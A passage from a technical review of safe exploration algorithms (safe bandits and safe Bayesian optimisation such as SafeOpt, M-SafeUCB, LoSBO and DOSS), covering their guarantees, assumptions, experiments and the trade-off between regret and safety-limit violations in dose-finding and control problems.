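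The proof splits the loss into one part from overestimating the reward and another from choosing too low a level because the harm estimate is pessimistic. If the harm estimate is too high by some amount, the response s(a) falls by at most that amount divided by γ, so a small limit makes the bound worse. Both parts of the loss shrink as the confidence regions shrink.

A second version of the theorem replaces the weighted sums with general functions of the context. Its bound depends on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of contexts in which each one can still surprise a searcher who has seen all the earlier ones.

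The benchmark for regret is a policy chosen using the true weights but subject to the same outcome rule, so regret does not include the reward lost because of the rule. If reward equals the level in the example, the best policy under the average-harm rule has a reward of 0.80 per round and the benchmark has 0.54. Over 10,000 rounds, this lost reward totals about 2,600. The bound does not contain δ because a stricter δ lowers the benchmark's reward along with the algorithm's.

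### What the experiments measured

Dragazis and Pacchiano first used simulated problems with 5 or 10 measurements per context, random weights and 10,000 rounds, repeated with five random seeds. They compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only average harm, as Pacchiano and colleagues do. These are the shares of rounds in which harm exceeded the limit:

| Limit | Outcome rule | Average-harm rule |
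| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

The baseline probably stays well below 50% because the simulation draws random weights, which give about half of the contexts a negative average reward. The best choice for those contexts is level 0, where harm is zero. A higher limit also lets more contexts reach full level with harm still below the limit.

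The outcome rule clearly prevents most violations, but the paper does not give the δ behind these figures, so the table cannot show how much of its allowance the algorithm uses. The paper also does not compare the two methods' rewards, so it is unknown how much reward is lost in exchange for the lower violation rate on these problems.

Ayala-Romero and colleagues measured how much more power their 5G network used when harm had to stay below the limit with high probability, not just on average. Their method trains neural networks to predict quantiles of each outcome, such as the value that harm exceeds only 0.5% of the time. During training, the penalty for predicting this value too low is 199 times the penalty for predicting it too high by the same amount. Another network then chooses the setting and receives a penalty if the predicted quantile breaks the limit. After 1,500 rounds of training,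 the method almost never missed the reliability target, and it used 8.5% more power on average than a version that predicted only averages. Unlike High-Probability Constrained UCB, it has no proof of safety, and it can break the limit while learning.

Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested a variant of their algorithm that needs less computation and plays the safe starting level in half of the rounds. Its regret was comparable to the original's in the simulations, but over a long enough run it must fall behind, because the rounds at the starting level keep losing reward at the same rate.

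Their other test used NASA measurements of ageing lithium-ion batteries. The level was the electric current, the reward was the change in voltage and the harm was the temperature. A language model turned the records of the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear model to about half of the data, treated its weights as the true ones and ran the algorithm on the rest. The contexts were therefore real, but the test could not show whether batteries follow a linear model. The researchers reported regret but not violations.

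### When the assumptions fail

The assumed response curve must be correct. Suppose the searcher assumes s(a) = a, but the true curve is a², and a cautious early phase has produced plenty of data, all from level 0.3. Average harm there is 0.045. The algorithm divides this by 0.3 and estimates that average harm at full level is 0.15. The outcome rule then allows level 1, where average harm is really 0.5 and, with normal noise, 84% of outcomes exceed the limit. The confidence regions do not reflect this error because they are calculated from the assumed curve. The model also uses one curve for every patient, so it cannot represent patients whose harm rises steeply only at high levels.

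The noise may not vanish at low levels either. *Population pharmacokinetics of fosmidomycin and clindamycin in combination with artesunate*, a malaria drug study, found that the remaining variation in drug concentrations was best described by combining a part proportional to the concentration with a constant part. Adding independent constant noise of 0.05 to the example lowers the safe level from 0.54 to 0.47. It also makes the rescaling unreliable at low levels, because dividing a reading from level 0.1 by 0.1 turns constant noise of 0.05 into 0.5.

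If the noise bound σ is set at 0.1 but should be 0.2, level 0.54 exceeds the limit 11% of the time under normal noise, and the guaranteed maximum rises from 5% to 47%. Some kinds of noise have no valid σ. The malaria study assumes that differences between patients follow a log-normal distribution, whose upper tail is too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. If exposure has a log-normal spread of 50% and the searcher uses its standard deviation as σ, a rule meant to allow excesses 0.1% of the time allows them about 0.7% of the time.

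Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown σ with a cautious estimate from the data. Other methods learn how the noise changes with the setting. *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization* (2021) repeats each trial several times to estimate both the average and the variance. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) uses fewer trials by adapting the number of repeats to the remaining uncertainty. Both methods look for settings that balance good performance against low variance, but neither enforces a limit on outcomes.

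In *Constrained Contextual Online Decision Making*, Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025) estimate whole distributions of outcomes, so they can set a limit on the variance. But their algorithm starts by trying every action once, some of which may be unsafe.

The outcome rule can also be too cautious, because it treats all noise in the readings as real variation in harm, although some of it may be measurement error. If half of the variance in the example were measurement error, a searcher who knew this could go up to 0.59.

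### A small risk repeated thousands of times

A δ of 0.05 allows about 500 excessive outcomes in 10,000 rounds. If each round independently had a 5% chance of an excessive outcome, at least one would be more likely than not within 14 rounds.

To limit the chance of any excess during the whole run, the searcher can divide the allowance among the rounds, as with repeated tests. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does this for control systems. With equal shares and a total of 5%, the example gives:

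| Rounds | δ for each round | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.37 |

The level falls slowly because the margin grows only with the square root of a logarithm. However, the later rows assume the noise is sub-Gaussian far out in its tail, where a searcher has almost no data to check this. Treating the same person repeatedly is also a problem, because a patient with slow clearance has high exposure every time. The noise is then not independent between rounds, and the excesses come in clusters.

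*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) controls the share of rounds that break the limit, without assuming a noise distribution. It builds on a version of SafeOpt that widens its safety margin after each violation and narrows it slightly after each round without one. If violations become too frequent, the margin grows until only the settings known to be safe from the start remain available.

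They want to keep a new treatment from doing much worse than standard care would have done for the same patient. The outcome under standard care is never observed, so they estimate a cautious bound for it from earlier patients and lower the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in the bound. The method relies on violations to trigger more caution, so it suits a limit that people can occasionally exceed but not one where a single excess could kill.

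## What if the safe limit depends on other variables?

If harm also depends on other variables x, such as a patient's age or the dose of a second drug, the search has to find a curve of safe limits, a*(x), instead of a single level. High-Probability Constrained UCB adjusts the level to each patient, but it assumes that one known response curve fits everyone. The searches below assume only that harm changes smoothly with a and x, though some also assume that it rises with a.

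Suppose harm in the running example depends on age, x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

g(a, x) = 0.1 + (0.3 + 0.4x)·a.

With γ = 0.4, the largest safe level is 1 for the youngest patients, 0.6 in the middle of the age range and 0.43 for the oldest. The largest level safe for everyone is therefore 0.43, less than half of what the youngest could take. A separate search for each age group would avoid this loss, but the safe search that ended at level 0.516 took 1,126 trials, so 20 age groups would need about 22,500. Patients of similar age tolerate similar doses, so a trial at one age should also provide some information about nearby ages.

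### A best guess and an uncertainty at every point

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a best guess and an uncertainty at every point, even untried ones. A point z is now a pair, such as level 0.5 at age 0.2. The model starts from a kernel, k(z, z′), which sets how similar the harm at z and z′ is assumed to be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points. The length scale ℓ determines how far from a reading the model can still use it to estimate harm.

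The best guess ĝ(z) and the uncertainty u(z), which is a standard deviation, are

ĝ(z) = kᵀM⁻¹y and u(z)² = k(z, z) − kᵀM⁻¹k.

The vector y holds the readings, and the vector k holds the kernel values between z and the points already tried. M is the matrix of kernel values among the tried points, with the assumed noise variance added to each diagonal entry.

With ℓ = 0.3, one exact reading at age 0.2 reduces the uncertainty at the same level to 32% of its starting value for age 0.3, 80% for age 0.5 and 99% for age 0.8.

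The upper bound on harm is ĝ(z) + β·u(z), so β·u(z) takes the place of the half-width w. The factor β has to be large enough for the bound to hold at every point and after every trial. Losalka and Scarlett use a result that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017:

β = B + σ·√(2·(I + 1 + log(1/δ))).

σ and δ have their usual meanings. I is the maximum information gain, the most the searcher could have learned about harm from the same number of ideally placed trials. B is a bound on the harm function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel.

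Under the squared exponential kernel, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over one length scale ℓ has a norm of at least 1.26, and one that rises as much over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. A function with norm B has a slope of at most B/ℓ, so B limits the safe step as the Lipschitz constant L did. Suppose an exact reading at level 0 shows harm of 0.1, and ℓ is 0.3. With B = 1, the upper bound on harm stays below 0.4 up to about level 0.09, but with B = 10 it stays below 0.4 only up to about level 0.009.

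The search's safety depends heavily on β. Far from any trial, the best guess in these models returns to zero, which would mean no harm, and only the term β·u(z) stops the search from treating unexplored levels as safe.

### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. In their problem, one function measures performance, which must never fall below a threshold. Later versions separate reward from harm. In terms of a harm limit, and following the account by Fiedler and colleagues, each round has four steps:

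1. Update the safe set. Add every point z′ that lies within a safe step of a point z already in the set, meaning that the upper bound on harm at z plus L times the distance to z′ is at most γ.
2. Find the possible maximisers. These are safe points whose optimistic reward is at least as high as the best pessimistic reward in the safe set.
3. Find the possible expanders. These are safe points that could certify at least one new point if their harm turned out to be as low as the confidence interval allows.
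4. Try whichever maximiser or expander has the widest confidence interval.

SafeOpt needs expanders because the best safe setting may lie outside the current safe set. A point with a poor reward can still be worth a trial if it borders on unexplored settings. Finding expanders takes a lot of computation. If half of a grid of 200 levels by 200 ages is certified, the search may have to compare 20,000 safe points with 20,000 uncertified ones in each round, or 400 million pairs. Fiedler and colleagues note that such grids become impractical beyond about three dimensions.

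### The region a search can reach

SafeOpt is guaranteed to find the best setting only within the reachable safe set. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, define this set as the settings a search can explore from its safe seed, at a given accuracy, without passing through unsafe ones. They tune mobile-phone antennas, where testing a new setting can take a day and a bad setting can leave users without coverage.

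Suppose an antenna is safe when tilted by 2 to 5 degrees or by 8 to 10 degrees, but not in between. A search that starts at 3 degrees will never try 9, because a Lipschitz step certifies everything up to its end point and so cannot jump over an unsafe stretch. More trials do not help, because the shape of the harm curve and the position of the seed determine which safe range the search can reach.

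Castell Blasco and Bouton avoid this problem by using data from another antenna. Their method finds the antenna whose past results correlate best with those of the new one, takes ten predicted points from that antenna's model and adds them to the new antenna's model before the search begins. In one simulated run, this opened three separate safe regions. The method compares the antennas on beam width because the new antenna has no results for tilt yet. In their simulations, antennas that responded similarly to changes in beam width also responded similarly to changes in tilt. If that did not hold, the borrowed data could make an unsafe region look safe.

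### How M-SafeUCB uses monotonicity

If harm rises with the action level and level 0 is safe for every x, the search can reach every safe region. At any age, it can start from level 0 and raise the level without passing through unsafe points.

Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm for this case is called M-SafeUCB. Each round works as follows:

1. For each x, find the highest level at which the upper bound on harm equals γ. If the bound is above γ at every level, use level 0. If it is below γ at every level, leave this x out, because all its levels are already certified.
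2. Among these candidates, try the one with the greatest uncertainty, u.
3. Update the Gaussian process with the new reading.

Suppose that after some trials the candidates for three ages are:

| Age x | True a* | Candidate level | True harm there | β·u there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

M-SafeUCB tries level 0.20 at age 1, where its uncertainty is greatest. The reading will probably lower the upper bound there and let the candidate level rise. The reading also helps a little at nearby ages.

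This makes a separate list of expanders unnecessary. For each age, the candidate is the highest level the search can currently certify, so a trial there is the natural way to extend the safe range. If reward rises with the level, the candidate is also the best certified choice for that age. M-SafeUCB therefore explores and collects reward with the same trials. The model's upper bound may exceed γ at some level below the candidate, but monotonicity implies that this level is safe because a higher one is.

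### What M-SafeUCB guarantees

At each candidate with a level above 0, the upper bound on harm equals γ. If the confidence interval is correct, true harm there is at least γ − 2β·u. The unused room below the limit is therefore at most 2β·u, and the same bound holds when the algorithm falls back on level 0. Losalka and Scarlett assume that a single function measures both reward and harm, so this room is also their measure of regret. Summed over T trials, it is at most of order

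B·√(T·I) + √(T·I·(I + log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the squared exponential kernel, I grows only as a power of log T, so the average regret per trial falls towards zero.

A search could achieve low regret by treating only one age group and slowly raising its dose, which would reveal little about everyone else. The second theorem therefore covers the whole curve a*(x). After T trials, the highest certified level at every x either is the top of the dial or has harm within

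ε = 2β·√(8I/T)

of the limit, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on the rule of trying the most uncertain candidate. Every other candidate in that round has a smaller uncertainty, so the uncertainty at the chosen point limits the error for all ages at once.

Neither bound contains the number of settings. SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials grows in proportion to the number of points in the reachable region, so making a two-dimensional grid twice as fine in each direction roughly quadruples it. Losalka and Scarlett add that a much simpler scheme could match or beat SafeOpt's bound by measuring each known safe point repeatedly and then taking Lipschitz steps. SafeOpt's weak bound may therefore be due partly to its proof rather than its actual performance.

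M-SafeUCB's bounds are also loose. With β = 5 and an information gain of only 10, ε is about 9 after 100 trials, which is useless when harm lies between 0 and 1. Reducing ε to 0.05 takes 3.2 million trials. Tighter bounds exist for problems without a safety limit, but some of the methods that achieve them run trials in a few large batches. A safe search could extend its range only after each batch, and those few extensions may not be enough to reach the boundary.

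### The simulated clinical trial

Losalka and Scarlett tested M-SafeUCB on a simulated drug whose toxicity rises with both dose and age:

toxicity = 1/(1 + exp(−5 · dose · age)).

The dose runs from 0 to 1, age runs from 0 to 2 on an adjusted scale, and the toxicity limit is 0.9. Patients up to age 0.44 on this scale can take any dose. Above that age, the highest safe dose is 0.44 divided by age, which falls to 0.22 at age 2.

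Over 100 trials, M-SafeUCB traced this curve almost exactly and never tried an unsafe dose. SafeOpt and a method that always tries the most uncertain safe point were also safe and found the boundary about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have the lowest regret. SafeOpt's regret was considerably worse when its Lipschitz constant was too low, and even an optimized version could take more than ten times as much computation.

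The test provides little evidence about real trials. The readings contained no noise, so the algorithm was never tested on misleading results, and the formula gives a toxicity of 0.5 even at a dose of zero. Losalka and Scarlett also fixed β at 5 instead of calculating it from the theorem. Takahashi and Suzuki had earlier designed dose-finding trials with Gaussian processes, but they kept patients safe by raising the dose one step at a time and did not seek theoretical guarantees.

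### When reward can fall as the level rises

M-SafeUCB pushes every level towards the limit, which wastes trials if the best level is lower. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) therefore treat reward and harm as separate functions in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*. Harm must still rise with the level, but reward may rise and fall. Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, extends the safe range only where a better reward could lie beyond it.

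To judge this, the algorithm needs to know the minimum rate at which harm rises with the level and the maximum rate at which reward can rise. Let x be the dose of a second drug, and suppose that at some x the highest certified level is 0.5. Harm at that level has a lower bound of 0.34 and an upper bound of 0.4, which is the safety limit. If harm rises by at least 0.3 per unit of level, no level above 0.5 + (0.4 − 0.34)/0.3 = 0.7 can be safe. If reward is at most 0.45 at level 0.5 and can rise by at most 1 per unit, no safe level between 0.5 and 0.7 can have a reward above 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65.

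If the search has already certified a combination with a reward of at least 0.7, there is no reason to go higher at this x, so it stops extending the safe range there. It drops this x completely if the levels already certified there cannot reach 0.7. From the remaining values of x, it collects the levels with the highest optimistic reward and the boundary levels worth extending, then tries the most uncertain one.

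Dropping values of x makes sense when x is a second drug's dose, which doctors choose, but not when x is a patient's age. When every x needs its own best level, a variant of M-SafeOpt keeps all values of x and compares each boundary level only with other levels at the same x.

The regret bound is of order

(1 + C/s)·(β_g·√(T·I_g) + β_f·√(T·I_f)),

up to constants, where C is the cap on reward growth and s is the floor on harm growth. The subscripts g and f mark the quantities for harm and reward. The ratio C/s appears because the search turns an error in harm into an error in the level, and then into lost reward. If it knows harm to within 0.01, with s = 0.5 and C = 1, the level may be off by 0.02 and the reward by the same amount. With s = 0.05, the loss can reach 0.2.

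Losalka and Scarlett argue that the floor and the cap, or similar conditions, are unavoidable. Suppose harm stays just below the limit, at γ − 0.001, over a wide range of levels and then crosses it. Finding the crossing takes a huge number of trials, as with the small gaps in noisy binary search. If reward keeps rising across the flat stretch, stopping early gives up a lot of reward. If reward could jump, even a tiny error in the level could do the same. M-SafeUCB needs neither condition because it measures regret by harm itself, so a flat stretch just below the limit adds almost nothing to its regret.

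Their simulated trial combined two drugs. Toxicity rose with both doses, but efficacy peaked at about 38% with a dose of 0.25 of the first drug and 0.5 of the second. In another test, the reward had three local peaks, one of them in the unsafe region. M-SafeOpt tried no unsafe setting in either test, and its average regret fell towards zero. The multi-constraint version of SafeOpt kept testing the safe boundary in places with poor rewards, so its average regret did not fall towards zero. On a third problem, swinging up a pendulum with noisy readings, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

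The researchers calculated the floor and the cap from the true functions, which a real searcher could not do. When they also ran the algorithm with wrong values, overcautious ones slowed it down. Overconfident ones sped it up in these tests but could make it discard the best setting on a harder problem. All tests except the pendulum test used noise-free readings, and β was always 3.

### The smoothness bound nobody knows

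The safety of all these methods depends on β, which depends on the norm bound B. Hardly anyone can say what B is for a new drug or robot. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that lets people calculate a bound from ordinary knowledge of a system. The related quantity L is easier to interpret because it is the steepest possible slope, but a limit on the slope does not give a limit on the norm. Under the squared exponential kernel, even the straight line of the running example has no finite norm. The Matérn kernels that Losalka and Scarlett use in their experiments allow straight lines but not a sharp kink, such as harm that stays flat and then suddenly starts to rise.

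Programmers usually avoid the problem by setting β to a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and knew of no implementation that used the proved value. For a function with norm 10, the proved β is always above 10, so a value of 2 makes the confidence interval less than a fifth as wide as the theorem requires.

They measured the consequences by running each method 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with norm 10. LoSBO, in the last row, is their method.

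| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

Performance is the share of the distance between the safety threshold and the function's maximum that the search achieved after 20 trials.

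The shortcut is worse than the averages suggest, because a user has only one function. For the worst function, β = 2 led to an unsafe trial in more than a quarter of the runs. Choosing a very high B is not a good solution either, since even the correct value stopped 30% of the runs before they began, and twice that value stopped 68%. Nobody knows the true norm, so users can't tell whether their B is above or below it.

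The kernel can also be wrong. When the assumed length scale was four times too long, about one run in ten was unsafe even though the norm bound was correct. Losalka and Scarlett adjust the length scale as data come in during their experiments, but their proofs do not cover this. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that SafeOpt's guarantees need both a norm bound and the right kernel, and are often conservative.

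### Separating safety from prediction

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies settings with the safe step for noise of a known maximum size. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor model can then waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one, so users may set β to whatever works best.

LoSBO explored better than SafeOpt in the table because it could use β = 2 without risk. However, it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore properly on some unusual functions. They also developed a version for problems with more dimensions that needs neither a grid nor a list of expanders.

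The comparison favours LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes finding such a bound in practice as "not trivial". LoSBO also needs precise readings, such as those from a gauge that is never wrong by more than 0.025. It does not suit a trial that records only whether a patient had a side effect. A patient may have no side effect from a dose that harms most people, so no single outcome can show that a higher dose is safe.

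### Estimating the bound from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that L is about as hard to find as the norm. They still use the Gaussian process to judge safety, and they estimate B during the search. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates the norm of each and sets B to about the 80th-highest. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only make the choice of B more cautious.

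In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and missed the best setting with B = 25. The new method found the best setting without making any unsafe trials. It also tuned a real pendulum controller over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the settings in these experiments, the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 89%, and that bound itself holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee also requires the true function to behave like another random draw from the process that generated the 1,000 functions, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge is another form of prior knowledge. If real harm rises sharply at an untested level, and the random functions rarely rise that sharply, the estimate of B can be too low there.

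Readings alone cannot rule this out, because the smoothest curve through a finite set of points gives only a lower bound on the norm. The true curve may be rougher between the points. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, add points and track how the lower bound rises. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the bound should level off at a predictable rate, so they fit a curve to the successive bounds and extrapolate to estimate the norm. Their method needs noise-free readings from across the whole range. A simulator or a known controller can supply these, but a safe search cannot collect readings above the safe limit.

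Other recent work calculates the confidence intervals differently. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticizes the fixed β and derives intervals with a proved safety guarantee, but does not prove that the search ends in finite time. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each iteration. Both still need a safe seed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that B is known and argues that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge. Monotonicity alone does not remove this need, because it allows sudden jumps.

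The remaining choice is which assumption to trust. An engineer who can derive L from physics has good reason to use LoSBO. Someone with a reliable simulator may be able to estimate the norm in simulation first, if the real system is no rougher than the simulated one. If neither is available and occasional violations are acceptable, the method of Avery and colleagues controls their frequency without a norm bound.

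## How much reward does staying safe cost?

With exact readings, a search can find the largest safe level while losing almost no reward. When readings are noisy, a search that never exceeds the limit loses about √T in total reward over T rounds, and more if its safe seed yields little reward and is close to the limit. If the level can vary continuously, the search generally has to accept small violations of the limit to avoid the √T loss.

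### When overshooting costs more than undershooting

Suppose readings are exact, but a round above the largest safe level, a*, earns nothing, for example because an overloaded machine shuts itself off. In the running example, reward equals the level and a* is 0.6. A round at level 0.5 loses 0.1, while a round at 0.7 loses the full 0.6.

A shop faces the same problem when every customer will pay up to the same unknown amount for an item. A price slightly below this amount loses a little revenue, but a price slightly above it loses the whole sale. Robert Kleinberg and Thomson Leighton analysed such pricing problems in 2003. The IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with starting research on learning from posted prices.

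Bisection treats overshooting and undershooting alike. About half of its probes overshoot, and each overshoot loses that round's entire reward. After log₂ T probes, the bracket has width 1/T, so the remaining rounds lose at most 1 in total. The total loss therefore grows like log T.

Kleinberg and Leighton's search climbs in small steps instead:

1. Start at level 0 with a step of ½.
2. Raise the level by one step each round until it overshoots or the next step would reach a level known to be unsafe.
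3. Return to the last safe level, square the step and climb again.
4. Once the bracket is narrower than 1/T, stay at its lower end.

If the bracket has width W, the next climb uses steps of size W². At most 1/W safe steps fit into the bracket, and each loses at most W in reward, so they lose at most 1 in total. The overshoot that ends the climb also loses at most 1, so each climb loses at most 2. The bracket's width shrinks from ½ to ¼, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, so about log₂ log₂ T climbs are enough.

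In the running example, the total losses are:

| Rounds | Bisection | Small steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 trillion | 12.7 | 4.4 |

Over a million rounds, the small-step search takes almost 40,000 rounds to narrow the bracket, compared with 20 for bisection. It loses less reward, though, because it overshoots 5 times instead of 10 and nearly all its other rounds are very close to 0.6.

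Noise makes regret much larger. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) reports Kleinberg and Leighton's proof that, when customers' values vary at random, no algorithm can keep regret below the order of √T. Their own algorithm comes within a factor of about √(log T) of this bound. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

The same rate appears when harm readings are noisy. After t readings, the half-width w is proportional to 1/√t, and a safe search must stay about that far below the limit. Adding up 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the margin reduces reward by about 0.61/√t in round t, for a total of about 120 over 10,000 rounds and 1,210 over a million. These totals are optimistic because they assume every reading helps locate the limit and ignore the wider margins that repeated checks need.

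### Scaling an action back until it is safe

A doctor combining d drugs chooses a list of doses, x, with one entry per drug. In a linear bandit problem, average reward and average harm are each a weighted sum of these doses, and the doctor knows neither set of weights. The doctor has to find both the best combination and the largest safe amount of it.

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) treats this as a choice between directions, where a direction fixes the proportions of the drugs. If a combination has a positive reward, increasing its amount increases the reward, so the best action in that direction is the largest safe one. Finding it is a one-dimensional search like the one in the running example, with the overall amount as the action level.

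Their algorithm, ROFUL, repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the weights for reward and harm from all past readings, and build a confidence region around each estimate.
2. Among all actions that might be safe, find the one with the highest optimistic reward.
3. Keep its proportions but scale it down until its pessimistic harm is within the limit.
4. Play the scaled action and record the readings.

Suppose the action from step 2 has an estimated harm of 0.5 with a half-width of 0.1, and the limit is 0.4. Its pessimistic harm is 0.6, so the algorithm plays 67% of the action (0.4/0.6). The readings still provide information about the promising direction, and the algorithm can play more of the action as the half-width shrinks.

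This version scales towards the zero action, which has no harm. If the safe seed is some other action, the algorithm mixes the two. Let s be the seed's spare room, meaning the distance between its harm and the limit, and let e be the amount by which the candidate's pessimistic harm exceeds the limit. The seed's share of the mixture must then be e/(e + s):

| Candidate's excess e | Seed's spare room s | Seed's share |
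| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 40% |

The seed's share also determines how much reward the round loses. For small e, the share is about e/s, so the round loses about e/s times the reward gap between the best safe action and the seed. Since e shrinks like 1/√t, the total loss grows like √T × gap/s. According to *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, all known regret bounds for linear searches without violations contain the factor 1 + gap/s.

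A seed close to the limit is therefore not always bad. In the running example, level 0 has a reward gap of 0.6 and spare room of 0.3, so the factor is 3. Level 0.5 has a gap of 0.1 and spare room of only 0.05, so its factor is also 3. With several drugs, however, a seed can be close to the limit and far from the best reward, for instance if it consists mainly of a toxic drug that barely works. If such a seed has a gap of 0.6 and spare room of 0.03, the factor is 21.

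### Regret bounds without violations

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, studied a harder case in which the searcher never observes harm directly and must infer it from reward readings. This is possible because reward and harm depend on the same unknown weights. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from a small set known to be safe. It then chooses the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those it can certify as safe.

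If the best safe action is below the safety limit by a known margin, regret over T rounds is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. A long enough first phase certifies that action as safe, and the search can then proceed almost as if there were no limit. If the best safe action is exactly on the limit, the bound rises to order T^(2/3), which for a million rounds is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. A first phase of n rounds loses about n in reward, and the remaining error then loses about 1/√n in each of the T rounds. These two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3). The larger bound applies whenever more of an action gives more reward, because the best safe action is then on the limit.

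*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), by Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues, lowers the bound to about d√T/s by learning the safe range throughout the search. Its algorithm chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and keeps the policy's expected harm within the limit. The best policy may not have been shown to be safe yet, so the proof mixes it with the safe action, giving the best policy as much weight as the pessimistic harm estimate allows. The algorithm's choice must have an estimated reward at least as high as this mixture's.

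As Hutchinson and colleagues explain, algorithms of this kind compensate for the missing actions by inflating their optimism about reward by a fixed factor. ROFUL does not need this inflation, and it performed better in problems with less restrictive limits. Its regret is at most of order

(d√T/γ)·log T.

The harm limit γ appears in the denominator because the zero action's harm is γ below the limit. The full bound is loose. With two drugs, weights of length 1, noise of 0.1, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, it allows an average loss of 0.12 per round after a million rounds and 0.014 after 100 million.

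Finding the right direction can be most of the difficulty. Suppose the best direction has a reward advantage of Δ over all others. ROFUL then chooses a wrong direction at most about d²·log² T/(γ²Δ²) times. A version that is given Δ can identify the best direction and then use only that one, which gives a regret of about d²/Δ + √T. The √T term doesn't depend on the number of drugs because it comes from searching for the largest safe amount in a single direction.

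### Accepting small violations

A safe seed with spare room can be hard to find. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) gives an example with two drugs, where any dose of one requires a proportional dose of the other to control its side effects. Giving neither drug, an obvious choice of seed, is then exactly on the limit, which leaves no spare room for a cautious algorithm to start exploring.

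The DOSS algorithm doesn't need a seed. It is optimistic about both reward and harm, so it plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among all those that could be safe under some plausible set of harm weights. Suppose the half-width in the running example is 0.03 and the estimates are exact. A cautious search plays level 0.54 and loses 0.06 of reward, while DOSS plays level 0.66, gaining 0.06 of reward but exceeding the harm limit by 0.03.

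Gangrade and colleagues count only shortfalls in reward and excesses in harm, so rounds with extra reward or less harm than allowed cannot offset worse ones. Over T rounds, DOSS has regret of order log² T and violations of order √T, the reverse of the usual pattern. Its violation in round t is at most about twice the half-width, which shrinks like 1/√t.

The proof of the regret bound depends on which limits determine the best action. With two drugs, for example, the best action usually lies where two limits meet. DOSS can't locate this point exactly, but it soon identifies the two limits. Once it considers only the right limits, its optimism makes it play actions at least as rewarding as the best safe one. Regret comes almost entirely from the rounds in which it considered the wrong limits, and the number of such rounds grows only like log² T.

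#### Why one of the two totals must be large

No algorithm can keep both regret and violations at log² T on every problem. Gangrade and colleagues prove this using a problem where the only choice is the level a. The reward is a, the harm is c·a, and the limit on harm is ¼. The unknown slope c is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2, for a small κ.

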